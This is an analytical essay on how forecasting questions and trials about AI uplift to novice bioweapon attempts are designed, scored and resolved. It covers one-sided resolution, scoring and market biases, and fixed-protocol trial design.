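Suppose the year ends with no demonstration and the question resolves NO. Out of 100 situations like this one, the forecaster expected real uplift in 50, and a demonstration in 15 of those. The lack of a demonstration rules out those 15, leaving 35 situations with uplift and 50 without. The forecaster's belief in uplift should therefore fall from 50% to 35/85, or about 41%.

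How far it falls depends on how likely a demonstration was:

| Chance of a demonstration if the uplift is real | Forecast of YES | Belief in uplift after NO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 49% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 60% | 30% | 29% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |

In the top row, nobody is testing, so the question is certain to resolve NO and the forecaster learns nothing from the result. This row also has the lowest forecast, so its question looks the most reassuring even though it is the least informative.

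People who read NO as a finding of safety make a larger mistake than people who misread the forecast, because they lower their estimate of uplift from 50% to roughly zero when the evidence supports 41%. The arithmetic is sound, but we can only guess how many readers make this mistake.

Vets deal with the same problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Vets instead estimate the "surveillance sensitivity", the chance that their programme would have detected the disease if it were present at a chosen low level. That level serves the same purpose as an exclusion margin. They then use the sensitivity to calculate the probability that the country is free of the disease, given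 that nobody found any. In the example above, the sensitivity is 30%, and the probability of freedom after a year with no detections is 59%. A forecasting platform can resolve a question NO without anyone having estimated the sensitivity.

Evidence against uplift can accumulate over several years in which nobody demonstrates any. If the question is about one unchanged model, and real uplift would have a 30% chance of being demonstrated each year, three years without a demonstration should lower a forecaster's probability of uplift from 50% to about 26%. Questions about AI in general are harder because new models keep arriving. Polio surveillance has a similar problem, because travellers may bring the disease back. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, an Australian study of how well doctors would notice polio, found that repeated negative results build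 confidence that polio is absent only if the chance of a new introduction in each period is lower than the chance of detecting the disease.

The chance that a new model brings uplift can cancel out the drop in a forecaster's estimate after a question resolves NO. Suppose that, if there is no uplift yet, a new model has a 15% chance of bringing it each year. A forecaster who starts at 50% drops to 41% after a year that resolves NO, then adds 15% of the remaining 59%, which brings the estimate back to about 50%. Ten annual questions in a row could resolve NO and leave the forecast about where it began. If the yearly chance of new uplift were above 30%, the forecaster should become more confident of uplift with every year that resolves NO.

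Forecasts also fall during the year because less time remains for a demonstration, which has little to do with safety. If demonstrations are equally likely at any time, six months without one should lower the forecast from 15% to about 7%, mostly because half the time has gone. A chart of the forecast would make the risk seem to have halved, even though belief in the uplift itself should have fallen only from 50% to 46%.

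### Only YES comes early

A question about whether something will be demonstrated within five years can resolve YES next month, but it can't resolve NO until the five years are up. Suppose a forecaster's honest estimate is 20% for each of a hundred such questions. If four resolve in the first year, all four resolve YES, and anyone who checks the record then will find that every resolved question given a 20% chance came true.

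Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts still looked too low until every deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined the 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future, but including them made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent, for given forecasts, than excluding them. That is a large shift from 1.7% of the questions, and the bias would presumably be larger in a collection made up mostly of long one-sided questions.

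The bias first affects the track record, and it affects forecasts only if someone learns from that record. A forecaster whose 20% forecasts seem to always come true will start giving higher ones. The solution is to leave out every question whose scheduled date hasn't passed, whichever way it resolved. Metaculus already corrects for this in its public track record.

AI forecasters have a similar problem with their test and training data. New questions can take years to resolve, so researchers often test a language model on questions that have already resolved, asking it to forecast as if from an earlier date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that this can reveal the answer. If a dataset assembled in 2026 contains only resolved questions, and one of them asks whether something will happen by 2036, the answer is almost certainly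 yes. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports also lean towards YES, because journalists cover things that happened. They would report a laboratory's evidence of uplift, but not another month without any. A model trained on such questions could learn that a distant deadline means YES, which would raise its forecasts of uplift. Paleka and colleagues measured the leaks but had no proof that the leaks had changed any model's reported performance, so the effect on forecasts has been argued but not shown. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been known by the time of the test.

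### Impatient forecasters

Early resolution also changes what people report in the first place, if they would like their points soon. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that the usual scoring rules stop rewarding honesty when forecasters care less about scores that arrive later and only one answer can arrive early. Let q be the forecaster's honest probability of YES, e the part of that probability that falls early, and r the extra weight the forecaster gives to an early score. Under the Brier score, the best report is

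(q + er) / (1 + er)

Suppose the honest forecast is 15% and any demonstration would come well before the deadline, so that e is also 15%. If the forecaster cares twice as much about an early score as about one at the deadline, r is 1 and the best report is 0.30/1.15, or 26%. A perfectly patient forecaster has r = 0 and reports 15%. If the question instead asks whether the year will pass *without* a demonstration, the impatient forecaster reports 74% rather than 85%, which exaggerates the chance of a demonstration by the same amount.

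Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that forecasters adjust their predictions in response to the incentive. They concluded that existing forecasts of events that can happen at any time probably overstate the chance that those events happen early. They considered four remedies but still thought it inherently difficult to reward honest forecasts of such events.

A badly chosen scoring rule can make the incentive far stronger, even for patient people. In 2021 the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and several others averaged each person's Brier score over the life of a question. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out what this does to a question with a 10% chance of resolving YES after two weeks, which will otherwise resolve NO after a year. A forecaster reports p for the two weeks and zero after that.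 If the answer is YES, those two weeks are the whole life of the question and p counts in full. If the answer is NO, they are 2 weeks out of 52 and hardly matter. The expected score is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest, and so best, at p = 0.74. Somebody who believes 10% should report 74%.

Some people had noticed that the scoring rule encouraged high forecasts on these questions. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster's comment on a question about an antitrust lawsuit: "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points." The forecaster added that a negative answer would take years to arrive, and by then the score would probably no longer matter to them. Sempere and Lawsen don't think most people respond to this incentive consciously. But when Good Judgment Open asked whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date, the crowd's early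 forecasts were much too high, roughly as the scoring rule encouraged. They also describe a corrected version of the score, so the fault is in the platforms' scoring rule, not one-sided questions as such.

Forecasts on real platforms do seem to be too high. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked at Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions. On both, people significantly overestimated the chance of a positive resolution, and the effect seemed to grow with the time to resolution. Early-resolved questions can't be the cause, because they make forecasts look too low. Impatience might contribute, as might ordinary overconfidence, which Rethink Priorities found to be common among less practised forecasters.

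Forecasts also get more attention when the predicted event happens. Hoga and Lehmann compare their result to the "Forecaster's Dilemma", in which people review forecasts only after a disaster, so anyone who always predicts disaster seems wise. Similarly, if uplift is demonstrated, people will quote a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance, but few will check that forecast if it isn't. This pushes forecasts up too, but nobody has measured the effect for uplift.

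### Good scores for knowing who publishes

The best forecasters of one-sided questions may know more about laboratories' publishing habits than about AI. We can compare how much each kind of knowledge helps by giving forecasters in the running example different information.

| What the forecaster knows | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall odds | Always 15% | 0.128 |
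| Exactly whether the uplift is real | 30% or 0% | 0.105 |
| Exactly whether any real uplift would lead to an accepted report | 50% or 0% | 0.075 |

Lower scores are better. The person in the last row has no idea whether the model helps attackers, but knows which companies are running trials, how good the trials are and when they publish. Compared with knowing only the overall odds, knowing about the trials improves the score more than twice as much as perfect knowledge of the uplift. Somebody who reads the question literally as "is the uplift real?" and always answers 50% scores 0.25. That is much worse than anyone in the table, and worse even than always answering 0%, which scores 0.15.

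The ranking could change with other numbers. If a demonstration were 90% likely wherever uplift existed, knowing about the uplift would help a forecaster far more than knowing about publishing. But when demonstrations are unlikely, a good record on these questions is poor evidence that a forecaster can judge uplift, so choosing experts by their records will select people who are good at predicting publication instead.

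The same incentive rewards people for leaning towards NO. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money prediction markets. Only 38.1% of the resolved contracts on Kalshi resolved YES, and only 30.7% of the political ones on Polymarket. Some of this imbalance is inevitable, because when five candidates run for one office, at least four of the contracts on them must resolve NO. Still, a forecaster who starts from figures like these will usually look sensible. Paleka and colleagues add that on questions with a true 5% chance, saying 5% every time earns an expected Brier score of 0.0475. That looks excellent beside the 0.25 for predicting coin tosses, but it takes no skill beyond knowing the average.

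One-sided resolution pulls people's answers away from their belief in uplift and towards the rate at which reports appear, which is usually lower. This isn't a distortion for a forecaster who already answers the question as written. The calculation is exact for the made-up probabilities, but nobody has checked how much of the skill in real uplift forecasts is skill at predicting reports.

### Money that has to wait for the deadline

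On a prediction market, someone who bets on NO must leave the money there until the question resolves, unless they can find a buyer for their shares. For most of 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), people bet about $3.3 million on it. This market is a useful test case because the question is one-sided and nearly everybody agreed on the answer.

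Even so, for months a NO share, which would pay $1 at the end of the year, cost only about $0.96. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, explain that a buyer at that price would earn about 4.2% for locking the money up for most of a year. That is roughly what the money might have earned elsewhere, so a trader could be certain of NO and still refuse to pay more. They write the price of a share as

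price = probability × D

where D is the value today of a dollar that arrives at settlement. A price of 96 cents can mean a 96% chance of being paid now, or near certainty of being paid much later.

If the people buying NO set the price in the uplift example, a NO share costs about 82 cents, because NO has an 85% chance and D is 0.96. A YES share and a NO share together always pay $1, so YES costs about 18 cents. A reader would infer an 18% chance from that price, when the traders believe the chance is 15%. The gap closes as the wait until the deadline gets shorter, which is another reason the YES price drifts down without any news.

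Gebele and Matthes tested this on Polymarket contracts trading at 90 cents or more. The further these contracts were from settlement, the more their prices understated how often they paid out. Allowing for the delay removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern, depending on how they estimated D. They acknowledge that their estimates may partly reflect traders' real doubts, which would make the discount look bigger than it is.

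There were other reasons to buy YES in the Jesus market. *Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that buyers were betting that holders of NO would sell cheaply late in the year to free up money for more exciting bets. The post cited as a precedent a market on whether Kamala Harris would win Kentucky in 2024. It put her chance at about 0.1%, but the price of YES rose from 0.3% in late October to 1.5% on election day. Anyone who bought and sold at those times made five times their money without needing Harris to win. Commenters on the post offered rival explanations, including the rewards Polymarket paid for keeping offers open on both sides, the risk that it would resolve the question wrongly, and people buying YES as a joke.

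More generally, delay pushes prices towards 50%. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises the theory. At a price of 20 cents, betting on YES ties up 20 cents and betting on NO ties up 80, so a two-cent error in the price can be worth correcting for a YES buyer when the same error wouldn't be for a NO buyer. As a result, cheap contracts end up overpriced and expensive ones underpriced. Le found this pattern at long horizons in nearly every kind of market. Le's average slope for trades made more than a month before closing implies that a contract priced at 15 cents would resolve YES only about 9% of the time, though Le's figures don't show how much of this gap is due to locked-up money.

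The direction of the distortion is well established, but its size is not. Maresca cites a 2013 study of an older exchange, Intrade, that found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. In Maresca's own experiment, lengthening the wait from four days to two years moved prices by only 0.72 points, and paying interest on traders' positions removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. The experiment could compare prices with the true probabilities, which is impossible in a real market. However, all the traders were language models, which may be more rational than the people on Polymarket.

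One-sided questions are especially prone to distortion from locked-up money, because traders who bet NO can get their money out early only by selling. Traders on Manifold's uplift questions mostly use play money, so they don't lose bank interest, but they still can't use the same money in another market. Locked-up money pushes the price of YES up on a question that looks likely to resolve NO, and would push it down on one where YES is already trading at 87%, like the longest-dated of the Carlini odds.

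### When tests fall behind the models

In the running example, a test had a 60% chance of finding real uplift. That chance may fall as models improve, if testers have good tests for today's abilities and poor ones for tomorrow's. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this situation.

They put danger on a single scale and suppose that different tests can detect different levels of it. The estimate of how dangerous an AI system is comes from the highest level that any test has detected. They assume that there are no false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. How far it trails the truth depends on the sensitivity of the tests, k, which is the rate at which they detect danger at each point on the scale. If k is constant, then by the time a system is d units past some threshold, the chance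 that testers have noticed is

1 − e^(−kd)

At one unit past the threshold, the probability is 86% if k is 2 and 39% if k is 0.5. A forecaster would want these numbers for the "finds it" step.

In the paper's first illustration, danger rises by one unit at each step of AI progress, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. On average, the better tests detect that danger has crossed the threshold half a step late, and the worse ones a step and a half late. Bova and colleagues then suppose that testers have prepared little for the most dangerous abilities, so sensitivity collapses shortly after the threshold. The better tests now have about a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing, and the worse ones a 40% chance. The average lag for the worse tests falls to 1.27 steps, but only because it excludes crossings that are never detected. A forecaster who studied past delays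 between a capability and its discovery would also leave out the undiscovered cases, because they aren't in the data.

If companies race to release models and spend less time on new tests, the tests become less sensitive just as the danger grows. Published results would then level off while the real danger kept rising, and a one-sided question would keep resolving NO. This biases estimates of uplift downward, and the bias grows the further ahead forecasters extrapolate from published tests. The result is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivity of real evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Treating danger as a single scale is also a big simplification, because a model can be excellent at hacking and useless in a laboratory.

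### Why ask one-sided questions at all?

One-sided questions are easy to resolve because the resolver only has to look for existing reports. By comparison, testing whether AI helps novices do better in a laboratory took 153 participants and eight weeks. One-sided questions are also fairly clear, because two people are more likely to agree on whether a report met written criteria than on how much a set of null results rules out.

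Questions about the first demonstration also suit early warning. Bova and colleagues chose to track the highest level of danger detected because the organisations that run these tests mostly want to spot dangerous capabilities as soon as possible. A government that will have to respond within days if a credible report of uplift appears needs to know the chance of a report this year, and 15% is a good answer. It might reasonably prepare for the report without having decided whether the uplift exists.

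A forecast can change before a report is published, which is much of the reason for forecasting. A warning that waited for the report would be late by the full lag described in the previous section. If the forecast jumps from 15% to 30%, forecasters may have become more worried about the model, or they may have heard that somebody is funding a large trial. Both are worth knowing, but people need the forecasters' comments to know which explanation is right.

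The defence fails for somebody deciding whether a model is safe to release. A developer could truthfully say that forecasters gave a demonstration of uplift only a 15% chance, and later that the question resolved NO, even though the same forecasters still thought it 41% likely that the model helps attackers. A developer that didn't test the model or let anyone else test it could quote an even lower forecast.

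A one-sided question needs a title about whether anyone will demonstrate the risk, such as "Will anyone publish evidence this year that this model gives novices uplift?" The title "Does this model give novices uplift?" would be inaccurate even if the resolution criteria were identical. The title of the Carlini question on Manifold is about the risk itself, and many people will see its odds in a chart or news story without reading the criteria. The outcome needs equally careful wording. Readers are much less likely to mistake "no qualifying report by 31 December" for a finding that the model is safe than they are a bare NO, especially if a note lists the tests anyone ran that year.

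## Can a fixed-protocol test make a question resolve fairly in both directions?

A fixed-protocol question asks what one specified test will find, with the models, participants, measures and analysis named in advance. "Will anyone show that AI helps novices make a virus?" is one-sided, because only a YES needs evidence. A fixed-protocol version would be "In the next Active Site trial, will the share of novices who finish the core tasks be at least ten percentage points higher with models than without?" Testers have to count successes before anyone can resolve that question either way, so a NO needs evidence too.

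Manifold's question about pandemic agents partly resembled a fixed-protocol test, since its traders were betting on what the next study would find. But it didn't specify that study's design, and small design choices can decide the answer.

### What the question has to fix

The first choice is which models people use. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues added new models as companies released them, including Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. That made sense for a study of the best models available at the time, but the result can't be attributed to any one model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping to fixed model versions. A question written a year ahead can't name models that don't exist yet, but it can give a rule for choosing them, such as the leading general model from each of three named companies on the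 day researchers assign people to groups.

The question also has to specify whether the model's safeguards are on during the test, because a later jailbreak is less likely to overturn a null result if they were off.

The test needs to define "novice" and how much effort novices put in. Hong and colleagues gave everyone the same four-hour course in using LLMs before assigning them to groups, so the course couldn't explain a difference between the groups. They paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and banned homework. Even so, some people in the model group hardly used the models, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance how much practice people get with a model, which tools it has and how much computing it can use, because all of these could raise uplift.

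The baseline is harder to define than it used to be. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, and they let people read discussion forums but not post questions. If a question for 2028 counts AI summaries as ordinary internet access, the uplift from a separate chatbot will look smaller.

The measure includes the pass marks, and Hong and colleagues changed three of them. On the second day they added an easier standard for measuring liquid, so more people could move on to the next tasks. They also reduced the amount of DNA people had to produce, because the laboratory kits couldn't make the original amount, and later lowered the pass mark for the virus. They had good reasons each time, but a forecaster who had studied the original marks would have been predicting a harder test. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers who must change a measure to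 report the results under both versions. Whoever writes the forecasting question then has to specify which version counts.

The analysis needs rules about people who drop out. Hong and colleagues counted everyone they had assigned to a group, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Reflection excluded a participant who didn't finish its exercise with the Beam model. Excluding dropouts can change the answer if most of them are people the model failed to help.

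The choice of statistical formula can also change how a question resolves. Hong and colleagues had planned a test that is unreliable when few people succeed, and replaced it with an exact test before they knew who was in which group. Suppose a question had asked whether their trial excluded a gain of five percentage points, judging by the upper end of a 90% confidence interval. The simplest formula puts that end at 4.9 points, so the answer would be yes, but Newcombe's method, which works better with small numbers, puts it at 5.4 points, which would make the answer no.

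*Principles and Guidelines* gives a one-sentence template for reporting a result, with blanks for who took part, what they did, which AI they could use, how much the outcome changed, compared with what, and over what period. Question writers can check their questions against these blanks, because two careful people could resolve a question that leaves any of them unfilled differently.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

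The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach before Active Site's trial had results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents predicted what percentage of novices in each of the trial's groups would complete all three core tasks.

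| | Internet only | With models | Gap between the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Superforecasters' medians were less than two points too high for the internet-only group and about 11 points too high for the model group. Virologists' medians were too high by about 23 and 35 points, and biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. But the virologists' medians imply only a slightly larger gain from the models than the superforecasters' medians do. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory with or without AI, which a single question about whether AI "helps" would not have revealed.

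The ranking of the groups is uncertain. None of the reported comparisons between them was statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues found the same order in just over 75% of random resamples of their data. Predictions from seventeen virologists about one trial are too little evidence to show that virologists are bad forecasters.

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

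A small fall seems reasonable, because the outbreak question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the trial is hardly relevant to accidents at professional laboratories. The forecasters also agreed with each other more the second time, but they had seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not be the only reason.

For a repeat in 2026 with newer models, the median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%, with the middle half from 8% to 15%. These ranges show how much the forecasters disagreed, and a result could vary by more than that. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone would typically move the result for 77 people by about three points in either direction. The 2026 forecast may also be too low, because it was made before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that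 newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back.

### Why the null result was informative

People learn most from a null result when they expected something else. If models had raised the success rate to 27%, as the median forecaster predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about one in 280. Most forecasters presumably allowed for being wrong, so the trial didn't refute them, but it gave them a strong reason to lower their estimates. Someone who had expected success rates of about 6% in both groups would have learned little.

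The internet-only group also provided a baseline for what novices can do unaided. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in the post for METR that people had disagreed a great deal about this. That baseline will make it easier to interpret a gain of, say, 15 points in a later trial.

The design did not check whether any kind of help could have made a difference in eight weeks. A third group taught by an experienced biologist would have served as a positive control. If only 7% of that group had succeeded, eight weeks was probably too short, and the null result would be much weaker evidence about the models.

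### How many people does a margin need?

Suppose the true success rate is p in both groups, and the testers want to exclude a gain of δ or more. They accept a 5% risk of excluding a gain that is really as large as δ, and want an 80% chance of excluding it if the models make no difference. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. With p at 6.6%, the formula becomes 0.76/δ².

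| Gain to exclude | People per group, by this formula | By a more careful formula |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | 34 | 46 |
| 10 percentage points | 76 | 92 |
| 5 percentage points | 305 | 325 |

The more careful formula allows for results varying more if the true gain is as large as the margin. Both formulas are approximations that work badly when few people succeed. With 34 people per group, testers would expect about two successes in each, and one lucky person would raise that group's rate by about three percentage points.

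The required group size also depends on things nobody knows beforehand. If 30% of people succeeded in both groups instead of 6.6%, excluding a ten-point gain would take about 260 people per group by the first formula. If the models gave a real gain of two points, the test would take about 136 per group. Raising the chance of a successful exclusion from 80% to 95% would take about 133.

Hong and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect a much larger gain, so it was partly luck that groups of 76 and 77 people were enough to rule out a ten-point gain. Ten points is also a loose margin, since the models could double the success rate and still stay within it.

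### A sample question

The question below has four possible answers: the trial shows uplift, the trial rules out uplift above a given margin, the trial is inconclusive, or nobody runs the trial.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | What will the first repeat of Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial find? |
| Which trial | The first one publicly registered during 2027, before it starts, that randomly assigns at least 75 novices to each group and gives them eight weeks for the same three core tasks |
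| Novices | Adults with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the techniques |
| Training and effort | Four hours of training in using LLMs for everyone before assignment, then 39 four-hour laboratory sessions |
| Models | The leading general model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the day of assignment, without biological safeguards and with no changes during the trial |
| Baseline | The internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked |
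| Measure | The share of people who complete all three tasks, by the pass marks in the registered plan, counting everyone assigned to a group |
| Analysis | A 90% confidence interval for the gain in percentage points, by Newcombe's method |
| Uplift excluded | The upper end of the interval is below 10 |
| Uplift shown | The upper end is 10 or more and the lower end is above 0 |
| Inconclusive | Any other result |
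| No result | Nobody has published the result of a qualifying trial by 31 December 2028 |

The first two outcomes need an order of priority because a very large trial could both show a gain of two points and exclude a gain of ten. Under these rules, that result would resolve as "uplift excluded". A question writer who cares about any uplift at all would need a smaller margin.

The 2025 trial had five successes in its internet-only group. With that number fixed, this analysis would give "uplift excluded" for up to six successes in the model group, "inconclusive" for seven to eleven, and "uplift shown" for twelve or more. The model group had four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that one or two lucky participants can change a result based on so few successes. Changing the resolution here would have taken three more successes in the model group.

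The next table gives rough chances of each outcome for a trial with 76 people per group, if 6.6% succeed with the internet alone.

| True gain from the models | Uplift shown | Uplift excluded | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| 5 points | 28% | 28% | 43% |
| 10 points | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| 20 points | 96% | Under 1% | 4% |

If the models make no difference, the question will probably resolve as an exclusion, and if they help a lot, it will probably resolve as uplift. The test is therefore fair in both directions for large effects. If the true gain is five points, the trial is equally likely to show uplift or to exclude a ten-point gain, and both answers would be accurate. Doubling the number of participants would cut the chance of an inconclusive result in that case from 43% to about 11%.

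Parry and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing a margin by asking for the success rates themselves. Numerical questions make better use of a forecaster's knowledge and don't depend on whether a result falls just above or just below a cutoff. But anyone deciding whether to release a model will still need a cutoff, and it's better to set it before seeing the result.

### Does the answer apply outside the laboratory?

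A fixed protocol makes a question fair by narrowing it. In the sample question, "uplift excluded" would apply only to novices using those models on those tasks for eight weeks. Righetti acknowledges that the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect on biology.

But forecasters can estimate how closely the test's results relate to the danger. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a 2026 repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. Most forecasters also thought that success at the trial's tasks was closely related to being able to construct an influenza virus. These are only opinions, but they show that the forecasters thought the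 trial had some relevance to real attacks and didn't treat a fivefold gain in the laboratory as a fivefold increase in risk.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a trial run of its protocol on volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies. Its researchers would rather describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and they don't think regulators currently need a "go/no-go" result. Their approach is better for finding out why a model helped or failed. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues studied the notebooks from the Active Site trial and found bad advice that the success rates didn't show. But a forecasting question still needs an outcome that people can score. A trial can provide both that outcome and a detailed account of how people used AI if the researchers keep the notebooks and conversations.

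The choice of test matters more than either side of this argument suggests. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, and the models helped greatly on some but not on the long virology task. A question writer could probably get either a YES or a NO by choosing the right set. Someone with no stake in the answer should choose the test, preferably before anyone has tried the new models on it.

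### Slow, expensive tests

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. It ended in August 2025, but Hong and colleagues' paper is dated February 2026. Companies usually plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after they finish training it, so they can't wait for a trial like this one.

Righetti thinks cost is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run the trials. By his figures, a trial's cost is comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, which was about $0.4 million for a virology test and $2.9 million for Lab-Bench. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but doing so is less useful once most new models beat the experts. At the 2025 cost of about $12,400 per participant, a larger trial with 305 people in each group would cost $7.6 million, although the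 true figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

The delay matters less for forecasts than for release decisions, because people can forecast a trial's result as soon as they know its design. A company could then use the forecast while the trial is running. But Parry and colleagues' survey gives reason to be cautious about relying on such forecasts, since the median forecaster expected a gain of about 15 points that did not appear.

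### Tests that never happen

If nobody runs the test named in a fixed-protocol question, there is no result to resolve it with. Annulling the question is honest, but forecasters then get no score for their work, and they may avoid questions that seem likely to be annulled. The simplest remedy is to ask about trials that already have funding and participants, as Parry and colleagues did.

The sample question addresses this problem by including "no result" as an answer. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to no result, 30% to an exclusion, 15% to an inconclusive trial and 5% to uplift. Dividing the last three by the 50% chance of a result gives 60% for an exclusion, 30% for an inconclusive trial and 10% for uplift. Readers can then see what the forecaster expects a trial to find, separately from whether one will happen. On an ordinary one-sided question, they would see only the 5%.

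A company could also run the test and publish the result only if it was reassuring. The sample question makes this harder by counting only the first trial that researchers register before starting. If they registered it and then published nothing, anyone could see that the result was missing. Public registration might reveal dangerous details of some protocols, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register and arrange independent reviews of the methods before data collection starts.

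### Repeats and expiry dates

A result that rules out AI help to attackers covers only the models tested, so it should have an expiry date. After that date, nobody should cite it for newer models without a new test.

A six-month expiry would match the interval Righetti proposes between trials. For decisions that need constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. An exclusion could also expire after a specified event, for example when a new model does much better than the tested ones at advising novices on the DNA task. That rule would have ended the 2025 exclusion by now, given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about 2026 models.

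Vaccaro and colleagues want to use benchmarks to fill the gaps between trials. They would fit a formula such as

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the uplift that trials have measured, here as a ratio of success with the model to success without it, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β shows how much that score matters. Researchers would run a new trial as a spot check, or when the formula predicted uplift above a set level. The idea is sensible, but one large laboratory trial isn't nearly enough data to estimate the βs.

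Repeated trials can be compared only if they use the same tasks and keep careful records. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and recorded solutions that include standard task libraries and versioned evaluation systems. Each repeat also needs its own internet-only group. If that group's success rate rose from 6.6% to 15% by 2028, because novices had learned more from AI at home or the internet had better videos, comparing the 2028 model group with the 2025 internet-only group would exaggerate the uplift.

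Forecasters should get a separate question for each repeat of the test. A single question about whether any repeat will show uplift would be one-sided again, and one fluke could settle it.

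## What changes when the question puts the burden of proof on exclusion?

A burden-of-proof clause sets which side must produce evidence, and therefore how a question resolves when that evidence is missing. One-sided questions about uplift usually resolve NO unless somebody shows that the model helps attackers. A question writer can reverse the burden, so that the question resolves YES unless somebody rules out uplift above a stated margin.

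Suppose a question asks whether a model gives novices an uplift of at least ten percentage points at some dangerous task.

| Evidence by the deadline | NO unless shown | YES unless excluded | Three-way resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound study shows an uplift of ten points or more | YES | YES | Uplift shown |
| A sound study excludes an uplift of ten points | NO | NO | Uplift excluded |
| Several tests, none of them conclusive | NO | YES | Inconclusive |
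| No tests | NO | YES | Inconclusive |

The clause makes no difference in the top two rows, but most uplift questions end up in the bottom two. If s is the chance that somebody shows the uplift in time and x is the chance that somebody excludes it in time, the right forecast is s under "NO unless shown" and 1 − x under "YES unless excluded". The gap between them is 1 − s − x, the chance that nobody does either in time. With s at 5% and x at 15%, the same forecaster should answer 5% to the first question and 85% to the second. The forecaster's probability that the uplift is real is a third number, which might be 30%.

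### ChatGPT agent under each rule

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and work on a remote computer. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High in biology, which it called a precautionary choice. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. However, OpenAI's previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the company reasoned that several improvements could together take the model over the threshold even if each looked minor.

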